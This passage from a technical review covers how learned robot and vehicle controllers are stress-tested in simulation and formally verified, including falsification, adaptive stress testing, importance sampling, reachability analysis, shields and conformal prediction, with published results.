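Planning for the worst case can create bad behaviour. In an example from *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games*, a robot must satisfy "eventually, always charging". Without interference, the robot could take a reliable route to the charger and stay there in working order. But an opponent can move it away from the charger, so the reliable route has a worst-case success probability of 0. Another route carries a 10 per cent risk of getting stuck at the charger for good. The opponent cannot move a stuck robot, so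 the best worst-case strategy is to take that route for the chance of getting stuck.

If the designer wanted a charged robot that could still work, this is a failure that the formula counts as a success. Tests with stronger opponents would not reveal the mistake if they scored the robot by the same formula. Somebody would have to watch the robot or score it by a separate measure, such as the amount of work it completed.

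## How are rare failures found in simulation?

Once a specification expresses what the designer wants, testers can run the controller in a simulator and look for runs that violate the specification. The simplest method is to draw scenarios at random, with the same frequencies as in normal use, and count the failures. This takes far too long if the controller rarely fails.

If a controller fails with probability $p$, the share of failures in $N$ independent runs has a relative standard error of

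$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

Since $pN$ is the expected number of failures, an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. If the controller fails once in a million runs, testers would need 100 million runs to see that many. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a commercial truck-driving program 2,000 times in a detailed simulator, which took 26 hours, or 47 seconds per run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years on one machine. They would cost about $1.6 million at the $1.20 an hour the paper quotes for cloud computing, and testers would have to start again after every change to the controller.

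### Three different aims

Faster methods serve three aims that people often confuse:

- **Finding any failure.** The tester wants a scenario in which the controller breaks its specification, however unlikely the scenario is.
- **Finding the most likely failure.** The tester wants the failure with the highest probability in normal use.
- **Estimating the failure rate.** The tester wants to know how often the controller fails over all scenarios.

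A search that succeeds at one aim can mislead someone who has another. It might find 500 crashes that all depend on a sensor error expected once in a century. Even the most likely failure may contribute very little to the failure rate if thousands of others are nearly as likely.

### Falsification: finding any failure

Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the controller breaks its specification. The tester describes a scenario by a list of numbers $\theta$, such as starting positions, speeds and the moment another car brakes. The search then looks for

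$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \rho\big(\text{run of } \pi \text{ in scenario } \theta\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the STL robustness margin and $\Theta$ the set of allowed scenarios. It proceeds as follows:

1. The tester sets a range for each number.
2. An optimisation program proposes a batch of scenarios, the simulator runs the controller in each, and the program computes the margins.
3. The program proposes new scenarios close to those with the smallest margins, and a few further away in case the worst failures are elsewhere.
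4. The search stops when a margin is negative or the budget of runs is spent.

As in training, the margin guides the search because it distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to ship controllers trained with PPO. When two ships are on a collision course, the rules of the sea require one of them to give way by changing course. Each search varied the other ship's acceleration and turning over 20 minutes and used at most 320 simulations.

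A ship that never meets another obeys the give-way rule automatically, so Müller and colleagues measured the encounter and the required manoeuvre separately. Their search first brings the ships into an encounter and only then minimises the margin by which the ship meets the manoeuvre requirement. They also divided each distance, angle and speed by the fastest rate at which a ship can change it, so that every margin is in seconds. They required the other ship to obey the rules too, so that it could not cause a violation by breaking them.

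An ordinarily trained controller broke the rules in 4.3 per cent of random scenarios, and in 42.4 per cent of scenarios that the searches had generated to make similar controllers fail. But each search could take up to 320 simulations, while random testing would find a violation in about one simulation in 23. For a controller this unreliable, random testing may well need fewer simulations. Falsification is more efficient when random testing would find far less than one failure in the number of simulations a search takes. Müller and colleagues expect its advantage to grow as controllers improve, because the computation needed for a search stays roughly constant.

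Fuzz testing, which comes from software engineering, repeatedly makes small changes to promising scenarios. One such method, MDPFuzz, uses the controller's reward to choose which scenarios to change next, according to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026). Reward is a less direct guide to failure than a margin, since a controller can lose a lot of reward without falling, as in the attacks on walking robots. Kang, You and colleagues compared several fuzzing methods in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) and recommend combining complementary ones.

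### Adaptive stress testing: finding the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) trains an RL adversary to cause failures through disturbances that are as probable as possible. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and researchers soon extended it to cars. If $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $p(a_t)$ its probability in normal use, the adversary's problem is

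$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in failure.}$$

The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, which an RL algorithm can collect as a reward at each step. Warner and colleagues used AST on the truck program in a scene where a car cuts in ahead:

1. The adversary chooses an error in the truck's measurement of the car's position.
2. The truck reacts to the false position, and the simulator advances by one step.
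3. The adversary receives $\log p(a_t)$, so large errors lose it more reward than ordinary ones.
4. If the run ends in a collision, the adversary receives no further penalty. Otherwise it receives $-\alpha - c\,d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the closest the vehicles came and $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants.
5. The RL algorithm updates the adversary, and the next run begins.

The adversary for the ETH walking robot had fixed limits on its disturbances. In AST, large disturbances are possible but expensive.

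Warner and colleagues compared AST with random testing and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on them and repeats the process. The table shows tests after 1,000 training runs each for AST and DiFS.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
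|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

AST caused a collision in nearly every run but tended to repeat one pattern. DiFS found far fewer collisions, but they were more varied and much more probable. Taken at face value, the gap in log-probability means a typical AST collision is about $10^{600}$ times less probable than a typical DiFS one, so AST did not find the most likely failure.

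These probabilities also depend on the assumed sensor errors. Warner and colleagues drew each error independently of the last, with a spread that grows with distance. Under that assumption, errors in the same direction for several seconds are almost impossible, but a badly calibrated sensor would produce them routinely. The probabilities are therefore useful for ranking failures under the model, but not for predicting how often a truck would crash.

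The truck program follows hand-written rules, but AST and DiFS need no access to its code, so testers could also apply them to a neural network.

### Importance sampling: estimating the failure rate

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the test and then corrects for having done so:

1. The tester chooses a sampling distribution $q$ in which dangerous scenarios are common.
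2. The simulator draws $N$ scenarios $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from $q$ and runs the controller in each.
3. Each failure counts with a weight of $p(x_i)/q(x_i)$, where $p$ is the distribution in normal use.
4. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by $N$.

Suppose one road in 1,000 is icy, and the braking car crashes in a fifth of icy runs and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.0002. The tester puts ice in half of 1,000 runs and sees about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.002/1{,}000 = 0.0002$, with a standard error of about 10 per cent. Random testing would need more than half a million runs to be as precise.

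Suppose that low sun also blinds the camera in one ice-free run in 1,000 and always causes a crash. The true failure rate is then about 0.0012, six times as high as without low sun. The test has only about 500 ice-free runs, so there is a 61 per cent chance that none has low sun. In that case the tester again gets an estimate of about 0.0002 and an apparent error of 10 per cent. If low sun occurs once, that crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to 0.0022, nearly twice the true rate.

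Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn of this kind of underestimate, which can't be detected from the results. To avoid it, testers need a sampling distribution that covers every important kind of failure, so they have to know what those kinds are. Falsification and DiFS can help, since each new kind of failure they find shows testers where else to sample.

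### Describing the scenes to search

All of these methods need a set of possible scenes, which the tester can write as a short program in a scenario language. In Scenic, the language that Chang and colleagues used for ScenicRules, a program can pick any four-way junction on the map, send the tested car straight across and have another car approach at 7 to 10 m/s. Each run draws one scene from this set, and a falsification tool can search the set for failures. It cannot find failures caused by something the Scenic program leaves out, such as a cyclist.

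Adversarial scenario generation starts from recorded driving and changes how some of the other road users move. The changes must be plausible, because almost any controller will crash if another car can spin on the spot or drive through a building. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a recurring trade-off, in which optimising only for danger can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism can make the scenarios less effective at causing failures.

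Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, deal with this tension in a method called SAGE. A network trained on recorded traffic proposes several paths for one opposing vehicle. A program then ranks the paths. Any path that respects the map beats any path that doesn't, and among valid paths the ranking weighs danger against natural driving. Nie and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the network to favour danger and another to favour realism. The tester can then choose any mixture by averaging the two sets of weights:

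$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}.$$

The tests used scenes from Waymo's recordings and were run against either an RL driving policy or a car that replays its recorded path. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a collision and, for the tests against the RL policy, a penalty for crossing road lines.

| Source of the attack | Replayed car | RL policy | Line-crossing penalty |
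|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written attack rules | 100.0 | 65.6 | 6.15 |
| CAT, an earlier method | 94.9 | 30.3 | 6.97 |
| SAGE, most dangerous setting | 76.2 | 28.4 | 1.37 |
| SAGE, most realistic setting | 16.3 | 11.2 | 0.96 |

SAGE caused nearly as many collisions as CAT against the RL policy, with far fewer illegal movements. A car replaying a recorded drive crashed much more often than the RL policy because it could not react. The RL policy crashed in 11.2 per cent of scenes even at the most realistic setting, which suggests that little adversarial behaviour was needed to cause some of its crashes.

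Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, show that a raw count of failures can be misleading. They steer a diffusion model of traffic towards collisions, changing only a few vehicles and penalising departures from normal driving. In one comparison, removing the part of the method that enforces physical limits and traffic rules raised the collision rate from 51 to 88 per cent, but it also raised the share of runs in which a vehicle left the road from 0.10 to 1.44 per cent and the average impact speed from 2 to 17 m/s.

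A plausible failure can still be unavoidable. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that AST tends to find crashes no driver could have prevented, and they add knowledge about driving to its reward to discourage this. Warner and colleagues instead separated out the unavoidable collisions afterwards. Of the nine collisions that DiFS found, avoiding four would have required the truck to brake harder than 7 m/s², which it cannot do, and they attribute the other five to the planner.

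A crash was also avoidable if a second controller gets through the same scene safely. One version of Lee's framework searches directly for scenes where one system fails and another does not.

### Does training on the failures help?

Müller and colleagues added the scenarios their searches found to the controller's training, and Nie and colleagues trained an RL driver in traffic generated by SAGE. Both groups then tested the controllers on scenarios from other sources.

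| Test scenarios | Failure | Ordinary training | Training with found failures | Goal reached or route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random encounters at sea | Give-way rule broken | 21.7% | 10.0–10.8% | 75.1% → 44.3–46.7% |
| Traffic generated by CAT | Collision | 45.4% | 30.7% | 66.5% → 67.8% |
| Traffic from attack rules | Collision | 46.1% | 33.4% | 64.2% → 65.5% |

The ship controllers broke the rule half as often when they met another ship, but they reached their goal much less often. They turned further out of the way, and the reward evidently did not lead them to return to course in time. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much completing the voyage matters compared with following the rule.

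SAGE's result is better because the driver had fewer collisions while completing at least as much of its route. Drivers trained on CAT's traffic or on the attack rules had the fewest collisions in traffic from their own generator, but did worse in each other's. They drove about 20 and 30 per cent more slowly than the ordinary driver in SAGE's traffic. Training on one source of attacks therefore gives some protection against others, though the SAGE-trained driver still crashed in nearly a third of the scenes.

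Guo and colleagues retrained a rule-based planner on their generated scenes. Its collisions fell by 43 to 100 per cent in the scenes used for tuning and by 30 to 37.5 per cent in other scenes. These percentages could come from very small counts (a fall of 30 per cent could mean three fewer collisions out of ten), so the size of the gain is uncertain. In the other scenes, the planner's average acceleration also fell by 98 and 131 per cent at the two attack strengths, so it may have avoided some collisions by slowing down.

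### When the search finds nothing

If 2,000 random runs contain no collision, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the collision rate is below 0.15 per cent, provided the simulator samples scenarios at their real-world frequencies. A falsification search that finds no failures does not support such a bound, because it does not sample scenarios at those frequencies. Manganaris and colleagues therefore class falsification among methods that give weaker guarantees than formal verification. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds that common falsification methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

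A search may also miss failures because its own settings are poor. Warner and colleagues tried several learning rates for the AST adversary, which control how much it changes after each batch of experience. At 0.0003, the adversary caused collisions in 96 per cent of 300 training runs. At 0.001 and at 0.00005, it caused them in only 3 per cent. The truck program was the same each time, so a team that had tried only those last two settings could easily have concluded that the truck was robust.

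A search that finds no failures is more convincing if the same search, with the same budget, has found failures in a similar controller. To test this, testers can plant a known fault in a copy of the controller and check that the search finds it.

### Faults of the simulator

A search for failures also finds flaws in the simulator, because it counts a crash as a success even when a simulator error caused it. Some simulators also give inconsistent results. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially "flaky", meaning that the outcome could change between identical runs. They traced this to unintended randomness from sources including bugs and the graphics engine.

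The controller can be random too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a robot arm run by a VLA model among its test cases because the model may generate different actions from the same input. Testers should rerun each failing test several times. A scene that causes a crash in one run out of ten may still matter, but it needs a different explanation from one that causes a crash every time.

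Repeating a test in the same simulator does not reveal errors that the simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each failing scene in three simulators and treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all of them. This removes many false alarms, but it could also discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces. The method also cannot detect an error that all three simulators share.

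The problem is more serious with world models, neural networks that predict what a robot's camera will show after each action. They can replace a hand-built simulator, but they may be wrong about the situations in which a controller starts to fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models using 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes from a conventional simulator. In each pair, a robot controller's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes. When the same controllers ran inside the world models, the models understated this difference in 400 of 420 comparisons.

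In one pair of test conditions, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut a controller's success from 100 per cent to zero. Of seven world models, four predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs because the differences were large, so any imprecise model would tend to understate them. But repeat runs in the conventional simulator reproduced the differences almost exactly, so chance explains very little of the error.

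World models can also misidentify the cause of a failure. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one controller failed while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of runs and while placing it in 16 per cent. The world model DreamDojo predicted 6 per cent for grasping and 46 per cent for placing, which would have led engineers to work on placing instead of grasping.

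## What can be guaranteed about a learned controller?

A search through simulated scenarios can miss a failure. A proof covers every scenario that its assumptions allow, but it no longer applies if those assumptions are false. This section lists the main methods from the most demanding assumptions to the least.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Equations for the vehicle and its sensors, with limits on their errors | No unsafe state within a fixed time |
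| Barrier certificate | The same | No unsafe state at any time |
| Filter or shield | A model that predicts what an action will do, and a fallback that works | Safety for as long as the model is right |
| Certified reward bound | A limit on false observations, and test runs in representative conditions | A minimum average reward |
| Conformal prediction | Future data that resemble past data | An error limit that holds with a stated probability |

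### Enclosing every future state

Reachability analysis computes a region that contains every state the vehicle can reach from a given set of starting states. If the region contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe for the period analysed.

Suppose a car is up to 1 m to either side of its lane centre, so its offset $x$ lies between −1 and 1. A tiny network with two hidden neurons sets its sideways speed:

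$$u = \max(0,-x) - \max(0,x).$$

The car moves for half a second between decisions, so its next offset is $x' = x + 0.5u$. Here $u$ always equals $-x$, so the offset halves at every step, but a verifier has to establish this from the network's parts.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so $u$ lies between −1 and 1 and $x'$ between −1.5 and 1.5. The true range of $x'$ is −0.5 to 0.5. The computed interval is too wide because it allows $x = 1$ and $u = 1$ together, although the network outputs −1 when $x = 1$.

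Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on the input by enclosing it between two straight lines. For $x$ between −1 and 1,

$$0.5x \;\le\; \max(0,x) \;\le\; 0.5x + 0.5,$$

and the same holds for the other neuron with $-x$ in place of $x$. Combining the lines puts $u$ within 0.5 of $-x$, and $x'$ between −0.75 and 0.75. The verifier can also split the starting range at $x=0$. On each half, one neuron is always 0 and the other is a straight line, so the bounds become exact.

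Without splitting, the error grows because each step starts from the previous step's enclosure.

| Steps | True range (m) | With straight lines (m) | With intervals (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.75 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±0.56 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±0.24 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±0.056 | ±57.7 |

After five seconds the interval method allows the car to be 58 m off its line, when it is really within a millimetre.

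An enclosure can also grow because of its shape. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide, so eight such turns, each followed by a new box, make the enclosure 16 times as wide. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) blame this effect for their tool's slower results on vehicles that change heading. When the boxes become too loose, the tool bounds several steps at once, which preserves the links between the steps but takes more computation.

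### The largest systems verified so far

Every year, developers of verification tools run them on a shared set of problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for July 2026. The table shows some of the results for CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich.

| System | State variables | Controller network | Time covered | Result | Computing time |
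|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | Verified | 3 s |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | Verified | 8 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Verified | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary RL | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Verified | 412 s |
| The same robot, adversarial training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Verified | 2 s |
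| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

An undecided verification result does not mean that the controller is unsafe. Simulated docking runs looked stable, but the computed enclosure of reachable states grew too large to be useful. Training affects both how safe a controller is and how easily a tool can prove it safe. The two obstacle-avoiding controllers are the same size, but the adversarially trained one took about 180 times less computation to verify.

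Small changes to a problem can also decide whether a proof succeeds. Akinwande and colleagues converted the 2025 problems, including the drone problem, to fixed time steps. None of the six tools they compared, including CORA, could verify the converted drone problem.

### Adding a camera

All these controllers receive the state directly, as positions, speeds and angles. If a controller uses a camera, the verifier also needs a formula for the image at each state, and nobody has an exact one. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a neural network that generates the image. The network in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) generates exactly one image per state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also lets the image vary with a few physical quantities,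 such as lighting, so that a proof can cover a stated range of conditions.

One study analysed an emergency-braking controller trained by reinforcement learning. The car is up to 60 m from a stationary obstacle and travels at up to 30 m/s, and its camera image is 32 by 32 pixels. The study divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and checked each over 11.9 seconds of driving.

With greyscale images and an image network from earlier work, they settled every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). The best earlier method, from 2025, had left 38 per cent undecided. More than half of the new proofs came from combining the usual forward analysis with a backward one, which starts from the crash and finds the earlier states that could lead to it.

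Most of the crashes are weak evidence about the controller. The car's maximum deceleration in this model is 7.9 m/s², so in about 31 per cent of the starting states it is too close and too fast for any controller to stop it in time.

With colour images, 550 GPU-hours settled 82 per cent of the cells, and the researchers estimate that settling all of them would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. The network used to read the distance from the image was small, with 98,000 parameters. In ten GPU-hours, the researchers could verify 120 cells for this network but only ten for the benchmark's original network, which has 1.73 million parameters.

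This test is very far from a camera-based driving system, since it has one obstacle, no steering and no traffic. Adding the position and speed of a second car at the same resolution would create 100 million cells. At six GPU-minutes per cell, the time needed for greyscale images, they would take about 10 million GPU-hours. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes this growth, the "curse of dimensionality", as a basic weakness of reachability analysis. Even a finished proof would apply only to the network that generates the images. Akinwande and colleagues trained that network on simulated frames and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera.

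### A boundary the vehicle cannot cross

A reachability proof covers a fixed period, but a barrier certificate has no time limit. It is a function $h$ of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero in every permitted starting state. Wherever $h \ge 0$, the controlled vehicle must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. So $h$ can shrink by at most a fixed proportion per second. It can approach zero but never become negative, and the vehicle never reaches an unsafe state.

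For the car in the braking example, $h$ can be the gap $d$ minus the stopping distance on a dry road, $h = d - v^2/12$. If the car brakes at $a$, the condition becomes

$$a \ge 6\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the car doesn't need to brake at 60 m. At 40 m it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 33.3 m it must brake at the full 6 m/s².

An engineer can write this function by hand. For a robot with many joints, a suitable formula is much harder to find, so researchers train a second network to represent $h$ and adjust it together with the controller. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe two ways of doing this:

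- **Training on counterexamples.** A search finds states that violate the condition, the two networks train on them, and the cycle repeats. This often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify.
- **Certified training.** The verifier computes a lower bound on the condition over a whole box of states, and training raises that bound until it is positive. If it stays negative, the program splits the box.

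In one test on a two-dimensional drone model, a controller from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

To check a finished certificate, the verifier must show that every state in a large box either satisfies the condition or has a negative $h$. It first searches for a counterexample, because one is enough to refute the certificate. If it finds none, it bounds the condition over the whole box with straight lines, as in the lane example, and splits the box wherever the bounds are inconclusive. A GPU can process tens of thousands of these pieces at once. If time runs out before every piece is settled, the result is "unknown".

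### Filters and shields

A vehicle can also check each action before carrying it out. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a shield, which rejects or replaces an unsafe command, from a safety filter, which changes the command as little as possible. Runtime assurance monitors the learned controller and switches to a trusted backup when conditions leave an agreed range.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a filter that is itself learned:

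1. The controller proposes an action.
2. A second network, the safety critic, estimates whether the action keeps the robot safe. If so, the robot carries it out.
3. Otherwise, the filter searches for the closest action that the critic accepts.
4. If it finds none, a fallback controller trained only for safety takes over.

The controller also trains with the filter in place, so it learns to avoid actions that the filter would override. *FAITH* (2026) reports that training without the filter lowered the reward and slightly reduced safety. Its full method reached safety rates close to 100 per cent in two environments.

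The barrier condition can serve as a filter for the braking car, but the filter can fail when its model is wrong. At 20 m/s, a filter that assumes a dry road first starts braking with 53.3 m left. On the wet road the car needs 57.1 m to stop, so it crashes even if it brakes as hard as it can from that point.

A faulty sensor can cause the controller and the filter to fail together. If the distance sensor overstates every gap by 7 m, a car that brakes only as hard as the filter demands will brake for a point 7 m beyond the front of the obstacle. *Towards Safe World Models* calls this a common-cause failure and warns that it can occur wherever the filter and the planner share a camera, a map or an internal representation. Giving the filter a separate sensor would reduce the risk.

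Learned filters can also fail because the critic can be wrong in states that were rare in its training data. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) tested a shield on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The shield switched to a backup controller whenever the critic's predicted chance of success fell below 99 per cent. Under the disturbances tested, the robot succeeded 6.4 per cent more often than without the shield, but still less than 99 per cent of the time. The success rate probably fell short because the main controller took the robot into states that were rare in the critic's training data.

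A shield can instead learn its model of the world during use. In most of the test environments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a shield allowed about as many safety violations as one given the true model. Each update to the model changes which actions the shield permits, and the first update lowered the controller's reward until the controller adapted. A shield that keeps the robot out of unfamiliar states also prevents it from collecting the data that would correct the model there.

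*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a design that runs a short reachability analysis while the robot moves. The analysis computes a set containing every state the robot could reach in the next short period, and a safety controller takes over if that set includes an unsafe state. Looking only a short time ahead limits both the computation and how much the set overestimates where the robot could go. The safety controller's fallback action also has to be justified. A car may brake to a halt, for example, which is safe only if the driver behind can stop too.

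### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs only examples of normal operation, not a list of unsafe actions. One common method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, allowing for how much the data vary in each direction. The detector raises an alarm when this distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

A controller can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail in familiar conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five such detectors on the robot-arm model $\pi_{0.5}$. They predicted failure with a balanced accuracy of 54 to 64 per cent on familiar tasks and 55 to 70 per cent on new ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a real arm, the Mahalanobis detector scored 63 to 78 per cent.

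Monitors that follow the robot's motion have done better on hardware. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated runs to predict a humanoid's next sensor readings, 50 times a second, and treated large deviations from the predictions as a warning. In 78 trials on the real robot, the monitor detected 89 per cent of the abnormal runs. Such a warning would come too late for the braking car on a wet road, because the car's motion looks normal until it brakes.

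*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) switches a humanoid from walking to a balancing controller when a network predicts that it will soon be unable to recover, or when the prediction is very uncertain. In simulation, this reduced falls at every level of disturbance, and there were no false alarms in undisturbed walking. Under the strongest disturbances, a confident prediction of a fall came on average 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground, which may be enough time to soften the fall. The paper reports no failure rates for its hardware demonstration.

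*RoboMonitor* (2026) tested detection and recovery together on a real robot that packs reels. In 40 trials, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15, completing 35 trials with no false recoveries. With only 18 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 59 to 96 per cent. Each check took about 0.2 seconds, which is acceptable for packing, but a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m in that time.

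### A minimum reward under attack

None of these monitors guarantees how a controller will perform when an adversary alters its observations. Certified reward bounds do, without any equations for the vehicle. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) explains the basic method, called policy smoothing:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the controller receives it.
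2. Run this noisy controller many times without an attack and record the total reward of each run.
3. For each reward level $C$, calculate a cautious estimate $p$ of the probability of earning at least $C$.
4. Reduce $p$ to allow for the worst attack within the budget.
5. Add up the results over all levels to get a lower bound on the average reward.

If the attack's total size is at most $\epsilon$, the reduced probability in step 4 is

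$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \epsilon/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The method works because an alteration much smaller than the noise produces observations that the noise alone could easily have produced. For example, a controller that earns the required reward in 95 per cent of normal runs is certain to do so in at least 87 per cent under an attack half the size of $\sigma$. The figure is 74 per cent for an attack equal to $\sigma$, and 36 per cent for one twice as large.

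Here $\epsilon$ measures the alterations over the whole run, as the square root of the sum of their squares, so small changes to many inputs add up. In the left turns that Fan and colleagues attacked, the controller received about 26 numbers at each decision and made about 30 decisions per turn. If an adversary changes every number by 0.03, $\epsilon$ is 0.84. Keeping $\epsilon/\sigma$ at 1 would then require noise with a standard deviation of 0.84, which is 28 times the change to any single number, and few controllers could drive well with that much noise.

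*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends the method to objectives that give bad outcomes extra weight. In either form, the guarantee applies only to the noisy controller, so the vehicle must keep adding the noise while driving. The guarantee also covers only false observations, so a bound from test runs on dry roads does not hold on wet ones.

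### Limits from past errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose a car predicts where the vehicle ahead will be in one second, and its engineers have recorded the errors of 99 such predictions, each from a separate drive. They take the 95th smallest error, say 1.8 m. The next error will be at most 1.8 m with a probability of at least 95 per cent, so the car can plan to stay 1.8 m further from the predicted position. In general, with $n$ past errors and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the limit is the $k$th smallest error, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.

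This works for any predictor, though a bad one has a larger limit. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the 99 old errors and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. The 95 per cent is an average over possible sets of past errors. For a particular set, the true rate typically differs from it by about two percentage points.

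Distribution shift breaks the assumption. If the 99 drives were in light traffic and the car is now in a crowded city, the new error is more likely to rank near the top. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, state that safety guarantees based on conformal prediction "collapse" when this happens.

The car can also cause the shift itself. Once it keeps 1.8 m further away, other drivers respond differently, so the old errors no longer represent the new situation. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem in groups of robots whose safety margins change how they all move.

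Researchers have adjusted the method in several ways:

- **Weighting.** Past errors count for more if they come from conditions that are common in use. The engineers then need to know how much more common each condition has become. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that this is hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions, as camera images do.
- **Allowing for a limited shift.** If the new distribution is within a total-variation distance $\rho$ of the old one, the probability falls by at most $\rho$, as *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves in a different setting. To keep 95 per cent with $\rho = 0.03$, the engineers aim for 98 per cent and take the 98th smallest error. With $\rho = 0.05$ they would need 100 per cent, and no list of past errors can provide that.
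- **Reacting to misses.** The car raises its limit after each error that exceeds it and slowly lowers it otherwise. This controls the miss rate over a long period, but the first miss may already be a crash.
- **Updating in stages.** *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calculates the largest shift that a change of controller could cause and enlarges the limit to cover it before making the change.

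Rahaman and colleagues combine two of these ideas with simulation. A generative model produces data for the new environment, and a robust limit allows for the difference between that data and real data. In a simulator, their plans stayed safe under several kinds of shift, but the guarantee still depends on knowing how wrong the generative model can be.

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing the complete system, including the filter, in the conditions where it will operate. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for controllers with learned filters, using the number of failures in independent runs to bound the failure rate, as random testing in a simulator does. The method needs no model of the vehicle and works equally well for a camera-based system, but showing that failures are very rare takes an impractical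 number of runs.

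## Do test results predict behaviour on real roads and real robots?

Trials on public roads are slow and can hurt people, so developers do much of their testing on recordings and in simulators. Those tests are useful only if a controller that does well in them also does well in real use.

### Scores on recorded drives

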